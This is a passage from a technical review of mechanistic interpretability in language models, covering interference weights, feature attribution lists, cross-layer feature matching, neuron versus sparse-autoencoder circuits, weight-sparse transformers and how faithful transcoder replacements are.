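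A corrected list also depends on the sample of text used to compute it, an objection that Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) raise in *Circuit Insights*. Two features that are never active together on web pages may often be active together in medical notes, so a list computed on web pages may be a poor guide for editing a model that reads medical notes.

Another way to avoid interference is to study only features active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights among these features made sense. Features for a particular number feed features for combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, and these feed features for the sum. The resulting circuit covers many prompts, but it doesn't include what the same features do outside arithmetic.

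### Interference in a trained language model

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether confusing virtual weights are useless, because a researcher might have failed to understand what they do. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested this by measuring how individual weights affect the predictions of a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits.

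The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to the logits promotes "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. The model still correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E" because other paths outweigh the error. This is a convincing example of interference because the connection runs from a token to a logit, so it can't be the result of a badly learned feature.

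Large virtual weights can be useful or misleading, and their size alone does not show which. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters and to the Chinese full stop, and these weights improve predictions. Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights are to Arabic script and are useless or harmful.

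Turner and colleagues ranked weights by the estimated effect of removing each one on the model's next-token probabilities. The top connections from "IN" are plausible capitalised endings, with "T" first and "E" second. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effects raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most influential weights were nearly all helpful, but those in the middle of the ranking were a mix of helpful and harmful.

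Removing interference still left too many weights for a person to read. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights improved predictions on average, if only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4% provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights, almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect a better set of features would help more than a better way of ranking weights.

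One of their features, which is active on line breaks in blocks of computer code, also shows that a feature's direct inputs can omit the main cause of its activation. Its largest positive direct inputs come from the token's position in the text. The line-break token itself has only a weak positive weight, and spaces have strongly negative ones. The input from position has almost no net effect, because attention supplies a nearly equal and opposite amount. Attention to earlier code tokens such as "public" activates the feature. Spaces receive this input too, but their negative weights cancel it, so the feature is strong only on line breaks.

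### Comparing a feature with the model's own weights

Virtual weights connect one learned feature to another, so they depend on two entries in the dictionary. Liu and Deng instead compare each SAE feature with matrices that belong to the model. Let $\mathbf{w}_v$ be the embedding of token *v*, and $\mathbf{u}_v$ the direction in the unembedding matrix that raises its logit. Each feature then has four lists:

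| Calculation | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_v$ for every token | which input tokens activate the feature |
| $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_v$ for every token | which output tokens the feature promotes |
| $W_Q^{(h)} \mathbf{d}_i$ for each head in the next layer | how the feature changes what its token attends to |
| $W_K^{(h)} \mathbf{d}_i$ for each head in the next layer | how the feature changes which later tokens attend to its token |

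For the last three, they first normalise the feature's direction by itself. This is an approximation, because the model normalises the whole residual stream, but it hardly changes the ranking of features for the attention scores.

The method was applied to Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. A feature counted as having coherent output tokens if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. One feature in Gemma-2-9B, for example, promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Averaged across layers, 24.0% of features met all three criteria in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B.

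These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median scores of one layer. The share of features that passed ranged from about half with the loosest cutoffs they tried to about a tenth with the strictest. When Llama-3-70B was given only each feature's top five tokens, its answers matched the classification about nine times out of ten. That comparison included only features that passed all three tests or failed all three, so it left out the borderline cases.

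The pattern across layers is more stable. In both Gemma models, features with coherent output tokens are common in early layers, rarer in the middle and common again near the end. In Llama, they are almost absent in the early layers but make up over 50% of features in the last. Features with coherent input tokens become rarer through Llama's layers, and hardly any remain after the first third of the model.

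The difference probably comes from how the models are built. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and its features read and write along similar directions, so their input and output lists are largely the same. An early Gemma feature may therefore seem to promote a word when it mainly recognises it, as with the "primary" feature that Arad and colleagues steered. Llama uses separate matrices, and its features read and write along less similar directions, so the lists distinguish what a feature recognises from what it promotes.

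### Testing these lists by ablation

To test whether the output lists predict real effects, Liu and Deng sampled 100 features with coherent output tokens from each of 16 layers, eight in Gemma-2-9B and eight in the second half of Llama. For each feature, they took the text on which it is strongest, cut the text off at the token where the feature peaks, and set the feature to zero. They measured how much the logit of the feature's top output token changed. For comparison, they ablated a feature without coherent output tokens that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length.

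The first feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Removing it changed the logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with at most 0.13 for the other feature. The output list is clearly related to what the feature does, but the comparison favours the first feature because the token comes from its own list and the text is one on which it is at its strongest. The researchers matched the lengths of the decoder vectors but not the features' strengths, so they probably removed much less when they ablated the second feature.

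The choice of token can't be the whole explanation, because the first feature also had a far larger effect on the next-token probabilities overall. The results give the size of the logit change but not its sign, so they don't show that removing a feature makes its top token less likely, which is what someone using the list would expect.

Liu and Deng computed the attention score between every pair of features in each head of the next layer, then applied softmax as if each feature could attend to every feature in the dictionary. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, over 95% of its attention went to ten features. They called a feature a key hub if it received, on average, over 25% of the attention of the ten features that attended to it most.

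| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

In the Gemma models, the number of these features rises and falls every two layers. Gemma-2 alternates between layers that attend only to nearby text and layers that attend to all of it, so the pattern seems to reflect the model and not just the dictionary. The differences between models are harder to interpret because Llama's dictionary is twice as large as Gemma-2-9B's. Each feature therefore has more competitors, and a single role may be split between several features that all score too low to be counted.

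Ablation again supported the lists. In 93–100% of pairs, removing a query specialist changed the attention at its token more than removing a matched feature did, and the median ratio between the two effects was at least 43 in every layer tested. For key hubs, removing the hub had the larger effect in 88–98% of pairs, with median ratios of 9 to 37. But the absolute effect was small, typically changing the attention from later tokens by less than 0.3 percentage points when averaged over those tokens, although the change could be much larger for a few of them.

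These lists help interpret features whose output tokens make no sense. In both Gemma models, such features tend to have higher attention scores than features with coherent tokens, so many of them may serve mainly to direct attention. But the method covers only the next layer, so a feature that affects attention three layers later would have no entry. It also compares each feature with the whole dictionary, while in real text a feature competes with at most a few hundred others.

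### Checking the input side

Ablation can't test a feature's list of input tokens, because it removes what the feature writes, not what activates it. WeightLens, a method by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, tests the list directly for transcoder features. It first finds tokens whose embeddings match a feature's reading direction unusually well, then adds tokens that activate earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to that feature. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only those that activate the feature.

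This method produced a confirmed description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. These descriptions were about as clear as those a language model generates from a feature's strongest examples. However, features were active on text that didn't fit the description more often than with the model-generated descriptions, so even a confirmed list of tokens may be incomplete.

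Most of the features without a confirmed description seem to depend on context. One in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is active on words for many kinds of people and things. Golimblevskaia and colleagues traced which earlier tokens contributed through attention and found that the text had already mentioned these people and things or marked them with words such as "this" or "former". A list of input tokens could not describe this feature, because the same word activates it in one sentence and not in another.

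### Matching features across layers

An SAE doesn't automatically link a feature in one layer to the feature for the same concept in the next. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) linked features in adjacent layers whose activations rise and fall together. Many features had a near duplicate in the next layer, others became more specialised, and some had no similar feature there.

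Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, find such links without running the model on any text. They start with a feature in the residual stream after a layer and look for the most similar decoder direction in three other dictionaries: those for the residual stream before the layer, the layer's MLP output and its attention output. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The result suggests where the feature came from:

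| Similar feature in the earlier residual stream? | Similar feature in the MLP or attention output? | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | carried over unchanged |
| Yes | Yes | changed or strengthened in this layer |
| No | Yes | created in this layer |
| No | No | unexplained |

Repeating this matching layer by layer gives a "flow graph" of where a feature appears and how it changes. To check the matches, Laptev and colleagues recorded which matched predecessors were active along with each feature in Gemma-2-2B. In the first six layers, many features had no active predecessor. From about layer 16, a growing share had an active predecessor in the residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP. The last layers therefore seem to create fewer new features.

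They also removed predecessors to see whether the later feature became inactive. Removing the closest match deactivated it much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. But the choice made little difference for predecessors in the MLP or attention output. The similarity score therefore identifies causes best when a feature simply persists in the residual stream.

One feature can influence another even when their decoder directions differ. Suppose a later feature reads along its own decoder direction. An MLP feature with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to that direction and a strength of 2 adds 1.8 to the later feature's input, while one with a similarity of 0.3 and a strength of 20 adds 6. Matching features by cosine similarity would select the first, although the second has more than three times the effect. Features can also read along a different direction from the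 one they write, and cosine similarity between decoders doesn't take the reading direction into account.

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) measured how much is missed by matching features on decoder cosine similarity in one layer of Pythia-160M. Using 20 million tokens, they looked for groups of three features: one in the residual stream before the layer, one in the layer's MLP output, and one in the residual stream after the layer that tends to be especially strong when the first two occur together. When they ablated the MLP feature, the final feature changed by at least two standard deviations in 38,125 of 262,735 groups.

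In 88.0% of these strong cases, neither of the first two features had a similarity of 0.7 or more to the final one, so a list of only close matches would be far from complete. Even a cutoff of 0.4 would have missed 62.1% of the strong cases. But a close match is a fairly reliable sign of influence. When the MLP feature's similarity reached 0.7, ablating it had a strong effect 70.2% of the time.

The 88% figure can count the same link more than once, because an MLP feature that drives one later feature can appear in many groups, each with a different feature from the earlier residual stream. Ablating the MLP feature also doesn't show that the earlier residual feature was necessary. Droste and colleagues tested that dependence separately on the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, and removing the residual feature strongly reduced the MLP feature in 91.9% of them. Matching did better in a larger model,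 Gemma-3-4B, where it would have missed 53.6% of strong cases at a cutoff of 0.7 and 18.9% at 0.4. However, they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked groups in that model, so the two models' results are not directly comparable.

### One feature, several sets of causes

Many features seem to become active for different reasons in different texts, so a single list of causes averaged over all inputs would combine causes that never occur together. Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-2B by grouping the texts that activate a feature according to which upstream features and attention heads contributed. Features in the first layer had an average of 1.05 groups each, compared with 4.5 in layer 7 and close to 3 in layers 12 and 21. These numbers depend on the clustering settings, and some groups may be parts of the same circuit.

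The projection onto output tokens covers only the next token, but a feature can also affect later ones. For example, a feature in layer 21 is active on "on" and certain verbs, and it mainly makes the model write multi-token phrases such as "the basis of" or "based on". To find such effects, the researchers had to let the model generate 15 more tokens and trace the feature's contribution to each.

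A correct list of what a feature reads from and writes to may still poorly predict the size of an effect. Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested whether individual transcoder features changed the output as their descriptions implied, and the scores were low for every method, especially before the last layers. They suggest that other features have much the same effect, and that changing groups of features or whole circuits would be a better test.

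## Are learned features better circuit units than neurons?

A dictionary of learned features reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly and may split one concept over several features, and a different dictionary would give different connections. Neurons avoid these problems, so they would be the obvious units if researchers could build small circuits from them and work out what each neuron does. Early evidence favoured features on both circuit size and interpretability. Newer work has removed much of the size advantage, but the interpretability advantage is harder to dismiss.

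### The original case for features

In their agreement experiments on Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues also ran the circuit search with neurons instead of features. About 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of the model's performance, whereas fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of it. Eliminating the performance required removing hundreds of neurons but only a few feature nodes. These counts are not quite comparable because the feature circuits also contain error nodes, each of which is a vector of 512 numbers and can carry as much information as 512 neurons.

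Crowdworkers also rated how interpretable individual features and neurons were, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each one, they saw the texts on which it was most active and the predictions that changed most when it was ablated.

| Which units | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| The 30 with the largest effects on agreement across a clause | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| The 30 with the largest effects on a classifier of biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

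The features that mattered most for a task were easier to interpret than random features, while the neurons that mattered most were about as interpretable as random neurons. Features also worked better than neurons for reducing the biography classifier's reliance on gender.

However, the "neurons" in these comparisons were coordinates of the vectors that the dictionaries decompose, such as the MLP's output and the residual stream, rather than neurons inside the MLP.

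### Why the choice of coordinates matters

Suppose one neuron inside the MLP detects plural subjects. Its activation is 2 on "The teachers" and 0 on "The teacher", and it writes along the direction (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). All four coordinates of the MLP's output therefore differ between the two prompts, each by 1 or −1. A circuit of neurons needs one node to represent this, while a circuit of output coordinates needs four, and could need thousands in a real model. Each output coordinate also sums contributions from the layer's other neurons, so its value is hard to interpret by itself.

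Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured the difference in Llama-3.1-8B, using the same four types of agreement sentence and integrated gradients. Circuits built from neurons inside the MLP were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs, and the factor was about the same in Gemma-2-2B. They attribute this to the nonlinear function, which acts on each inner neuron separately and so encourages the model to align useful quantities with individual neurons. Nothing encourages this alignment in the MLP's output.

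The attribution scores fit this explanation. Inner neurons have more extreme scores than output coordinates, so a few inner neurons account for more of the total effect than the same number of output coordinates. The highest-scoring inner neurons are also spread through the model, while the highest-scoring output coordinates are mostly in the last two layers.

Even so, SAE features gave somewhat smaller circuits than inner neurons in Llama. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by changing the attribution method.

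### Relevance patching

Integrated gradients need several backward passes. Relevance patching, which Jafari and colleagues introduced in *RelP* (2025), needs only one. Like attribution patching, it multiplies the change in a node by a slope, but it computes the slope by different rules:

- It holds attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values on the prompt.
- It treats the activation function as multiplication by a fixed number, which is the function's output divided by its input.
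- Where the model multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, it halves the slope through each of them.

The second rule helps where the activation function is flat. Llama uses SiLU(*x*) = *x* σ(*x*), where σ rises from 0 to 1. At *x* = −1.28, the output is −0.28 and the slope is almost zero. Setting *x* to zero would change the output by 0.28, but attribution patching estimates no change. Relevance patching instead uses σ(−1.28), about 0.22, as the slope. Multiplying this by the change of 1.28 in *x* gives 0.28, which matches the actual change in output.

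The third rule halves the slopes used for gated MLPs, where each neuron's value is the product of two factors computed from the residual stream. If the factors are 3 and 2, setting both to zero lowers the product by 6. Multiplying each factor's change by its ordinary slope and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, while halving the slopes gives the correct 6. Without the rule, an attribution would double every time its path passed through an MLP.

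Relevance patching is still an approximation based on one prompt. In the earlier example of a feature that has no effect until its strength passes 1, the ratio of output to input is also zero, so relevance patching would miss the feature. *RelP* compared relevance patching and attribution patching with exact patching in eight models, and relevance patching came closer to the exact results, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. But when Arora and colleagues ran a benchmark of circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs, the two methods tied on average.

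Relevance patching made much more difference for individual neurons than for SAE features. With it, about 200 neurons inside Llama's MLPs were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement sentences, matching SAE features. Neurons also did well when the search used no paired prompts.

The figures of 200 and 1,500 come from different models and attribution methods, so the ratio between them has no clear meaning. The 200 neurons also don't explain the whole behaviour. Arora and colleagues held the other MLP neurons at their average values but let the attention heads run normally, so the circuit leaves out how information about the subject reaches the verb. The attention heads also ran normally in the tests of MLP-feature circuits, so the comparison between neuron circuits and MLP-feature circuits is fair.

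A small set of neurons can still have too many connections for a person to read. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness.

### Dallas and Austin without a dictionary

Arora and colleagues then looked for the "Texas" step that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with high attribution. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups as in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

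Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". Suppressing "Texas", for example, led the model to name the capitals of other states. This is good evidence that neurons can represent the intermediate step, though the researchers knew from the Haiku study which groups to look for and chose a separate steering strength for each.

They also tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions about state capitals, multiplying its normal strength by factors between 0 and 2. This alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions. The intervention was gentler than those in the Haiku experiments, which used negative multiples of whole groups of features, and its result was more consistent.

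### Clear labels or exact values

The neurons in the Dallas circuit are harder to label than their group names suggest. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

The agreement circuits are similar. One important neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages, which makes sense for the task. But the neuron with the highest score has positive activations on the English word "it" and negative activations on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Because an inner neuron in Llama can have activations of either sign, it needs two descriptions, which may be largely unrelated. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping and describing them automatically.

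The crowdworkers didn't rate neurons inside the MLP, so we can't tell from their ratings how much clearer features are than neurons. Still, anyone deciding what to remove from a model has to know what each unit represents, and a neuron with two unrelated meanings is a poor candidate for removal.

The main argument for neurons is that their values are exact, so a neuron circuit has no error nodes. Dictionaries can miss much of the variance in a model's activations. When Li and Subramani tested the public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on their own prompts, the share of variance missed ranged from 6% in the first layer to 53% in a late one.

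Neurons also require no extra training, so researchers can study them in any open model or at any point during its training. Arora and colleagues add that an SAE relies on assumptions about how features are arranged and how often they occur, and these may be wrong. They argue that work on new dictionary methods should compare them with neurons inside the MLP.

### Do the same units recur, and do they serve only one task?

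A small circuit is of limited use for removing an ability unless different examples of the task rely on the same units, which Li and Subramani call consistency, and other tasks do not rely on those units, which they call specificity.

They measured both in five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the two-name sentences described earlier, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions. They built circuits from two kinds of unit:

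- whole components, meaning attention heads and MLP blocks, of which each model has between 234 and 1,188
- neurons inside the MLP, of which each model has between 229,376 and 350,208.

For each of 1,000 examples, they took the highest-scoring 10% of units as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, *S*, contains every unit that appears in at least half of the examples' circuits. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

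$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they set a task's circuit to zero and recorded how far accuracy fell on that task, then zeroed each of the other five tasks' circuits and recorded the drop on the same task. The specificity gap is the first drop minus the average of the other five. If zeroing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points and zeroing the other circuits lowers it by 20 on average, the gap is 40 points.

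| Unit and attribution method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Components, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Inner neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Inner neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent but barely task-specific. When circuits are found with integrated gradients, ablating a different task's circuit hurts performance almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. The circuits overlap heavily, mostly in their MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP blocks. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so removing a whole block is likely to harm many tasks.

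The components that two tasks don't share are not much more specific, except for addition. Ablating the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Neuron circuits, by contrast, barely overlapped, except between the two sets of science questions. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit usually harmed performance on that task far more than ablating another task's. For the two-name sentences, however, ablating their own neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Setting features or neurons to their averages instead of zero gave much the same results.

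A task may still have a stable core of neurons despite the low reuse. Ablating the few recurring neurons lowered accuracy more than ablating the same number of random neurons did, and the difference was about half of normal accuracy. Li and Subramani also tried circuits of other sizes, but even the smallest contained 1% of all neurons, or more than 2,000 per example. If only a few hundred neurons produce most of the effect, as the agreement results suggest, the rest of each circuit may consist of weak neurons whose ranking changes from prompt to prompt. The test therefore can't show whether the top 200 neurons recur.

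### The choice of attribution method

Li and Subramani used two attribution methods to score how much each unit matters, and the results were only weakly similar. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores for the same components on the same example averaged 0.36. To compare whole circuits, they divided the number of units that two circuits share by the number that appear in either.

The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. The component circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the component circuits depended more on the method than on the task.

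A unit missing from one method's circuit may rank highly in the other's, so its absence from one circuit is weak evidence that removing it won't hurt the model's performance on the task.

### Features in the same test

A feature is supposed to stand for one concept wherever it appears, so we might expect feature circuits to be consistent and specific. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs for the residual stream after each of its 26 layers. The SAEs have 425,984 features in total, and the model's MLPs have 239,616 neurons.

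On average, the task's circuit covered 9.4% of an example's circuit when the circuits were built from neurons and 17.3% when they were built from features. Most of this difference came from addition, where coverage was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. On the other five tasks, neurons averaged about 10% and features about 13%. Component circuits in the same model reached at least 91% on every task. A dictionary four times as large did not make the feature circuits more consistent.

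Feature and neuron circuits were almost equally specific, with an average gap of 28.3% of each task's normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. For both kinds, ablating the addition circuit eliminated the model's ability to add, and ablating the circuits for the three sets of multiple-choice questions removed 55–72% of accuracy on those tasks. But ablating a different task's circuit also removed 26–31% of accuracy on these four tasks. Removing a whole circuit therefore has large side effects, even for the more specific kinds of circuit.

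The feature circuits were about ten times smaller, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. Much of this difference comes from how Li and Subramani defined the circuits. For each example, they took 10% of all neurons, but only 10% of the features whose strength differed between the two prompts. Each example's circuit therefore started with about 24,000 neurons or one to three thousand features.

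This test covers one model, one family of dictionaries and mostly short answers. It gives little reason to prefer features over inner neurons for their consistency or specificity, so their main remaining advantage is that they are easier to label.

### Training a model to have few connections

Researchers can also train a model whose own neurons are easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

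In a model trained to have sparse weights, each neuron can read from and write to only a few places. As Gao explains in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, weight sparsity also keeps interference weights out of the model, so researchers don't have to separate them from the useful ones afterwards.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything else in the model was held at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, "dense" model that predicted code equally well. Performance fell sharply when the researchers ablated the circuits and left the rest of the model intact.

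One circuit that closes a Python string with the matching quotation mark has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP has one neuron that is positive on any opening quotation mark and another that is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, which determines the closing mark.

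The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Someone who wanted to remove one of these units could inspect the other 32 for possible side effects. In a dense model, there would be far too many connections to inspect.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. This suggests that the model will fail on long nested lists, and it does. Dense models of similar ability fail in the same way.

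This is a stronger test than most circuits have been given, because the circuit was used to predict a mistake on prompts outside the original task. But Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they worked through because those circuits seemed simple, and the six channels they describe in this one have 283 connections, which would be hard to trace for someone who didn't know the task.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely to ever reach the frontier.

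As a partial solution, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect.

### How much of a sparse model can people understand?

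The circuits cover chosen tasks, so in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights on ordinary text. They removed a weight, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if it reliably accounted for most of the weight's effect on new text and applied to no more than half of all tokens.

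About 15% of the nonzero MLP weights passed in the sparse code model, and 9.6% passed in a sparse model trained on simple stories. In a dense model with the same architecture as the story model, only 1.5% passed. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that works.

Small circuits in sparse models can also be misleading. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on stories and again found smaller circuits than in a dense model. The difference was clear on two tasks and less clear on a third. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun.

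In another test, the sentence mentioned two people, and the pronoun had to match the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. Many of the resulting circuits predicted the wrong pronoun when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right one a probability of 81% on average. These circuits probably predicted the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's, which is correct only when the two people have different genders.

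Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can find a set whose removal happens to produce the right answer. One commenter on the post suspects that recent neuron circuits have a similar problem, but has not checked. The risk should be smaller when researchers rank nodes by attribution, as Arora and colleagues do, because they don't keep adjusting the selection to make the circuit give the right answer.

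## Does a feature circuit match the model's own computation?

Some of the circuits that Drori found in sparse models predicted the right pronoun by a rule that the full model did not use. Circuits made of learned features can mislead in a similar way, even when they are easy to read, because their nodes belong to a dictionary trained to imitate the model. The dictionary may miss part of the activation, produce the right output through a different computation, or contain features that another training run would not have found.

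### What the dictionary misses

The simplest check on a set of transcoders is to run the model with them in place of its MLPs and compare its predictions with the original model's. The result depends heavily on the prompts, because even a rough replacement will often get the next token right when it is easy to guess. The largest CLT of Ameisen and colleagues agreed with the original model about 50% of the time in a test that left out easy prompts. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a token accuracy of 59% for a CLT with about 590,000 features, trained on GPT-2 small. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts from the tasks the paper studies.

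Agreement on the most likely token is also a crude measure. The original and the replacement agree if they give "is" probabilities of 95% and 55%, but they may disagree if they give it 51% and 49%, a much smaller difference.

An attribution graph avoids such mismatches by adding the errors back in, so the loss appears as influence from error nodes. In the earlier comparison of transcoders, this came to 39% of the influence on the answer with the CLT and 63% with per-layer transcoders. Pruning the graph for a reader removes more. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report how much of the input to the important nodes still comes from features and tokens in the graph:

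| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Share of input explained |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 87% |
| 90% | 137 | 83% |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 70% |
| 70% | 27 | 58% |

The diagrams of grouped features that most readers see are even smaller. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

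The loss remains large in newer dictionaries. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Their best CLT left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, and one trained with a more common method left 32%. In a version with the same number of active features in every layer, the unexplained share was 5–12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the CLT use more features in the difficult layers lowered that share by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Arad and colleagues had suggested that features in the middle of a model play intermediate roles, so the errors may be largest where a circuit would be most informative.

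However, a replacement that explains less variance does not always lose more of the model's behaviour. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and corrected the output with a trained linear map. This explained less variance than transcoders did, but the resulting predictions were closer to the original model's. Some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct therefore has little effect on the model's predictions.

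A better test is to remove the error nodes and see whether the behaviour persists. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream errors from their agreement circuits severely disrupted the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that the interpretable part of those circuits depends on a remainder nobody has interpreted. But a circuit that passed this test could still be wrong. Even a dictionary with no error would show only that the outputs match, and two different computations can produce the same output.

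### The right output by another route

A small network built by hand shows how a CLT can get every output right and the computation wrong. The network has four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each either 1 or −1. It has to answer 1 if *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*, and 0 otherwise. It does this in two steps. Four neurons in the first layer compare the inputs:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

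If *a* and *b* differ, one of *e* and *f* is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The same holds for *g* and *h*. One neuron in the second layer then combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The researchers who built this network trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer formed a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is 1, and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. The other four handled inputs in which a pair was equal. A graph of this CLT would show no intermediate step between the inputs and the answer.

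The training objective favors this shortcut because it uses fewer active features. When *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 1 and *d* = −1, the values *e*, *g* and *i* are all 1. A CLT that followed the network's own steps would need three active features for this input. But a single feature with strength ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3) is 1 on this input and 0 on the other 15, so it can write all three values by itself.

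The sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of a feature's output directions. A feature that writes *e* and *g* has a length of √2, or about 1.41. Writing *i* as well raises it to √3, or about 1.73, an increase of 0.32. A separate second-layer feature for *i* would have a length of 1 and count as one more active feature. Because the penalty levels off for large values, the shortcut adds even less to the penalty than these lengths suggest.

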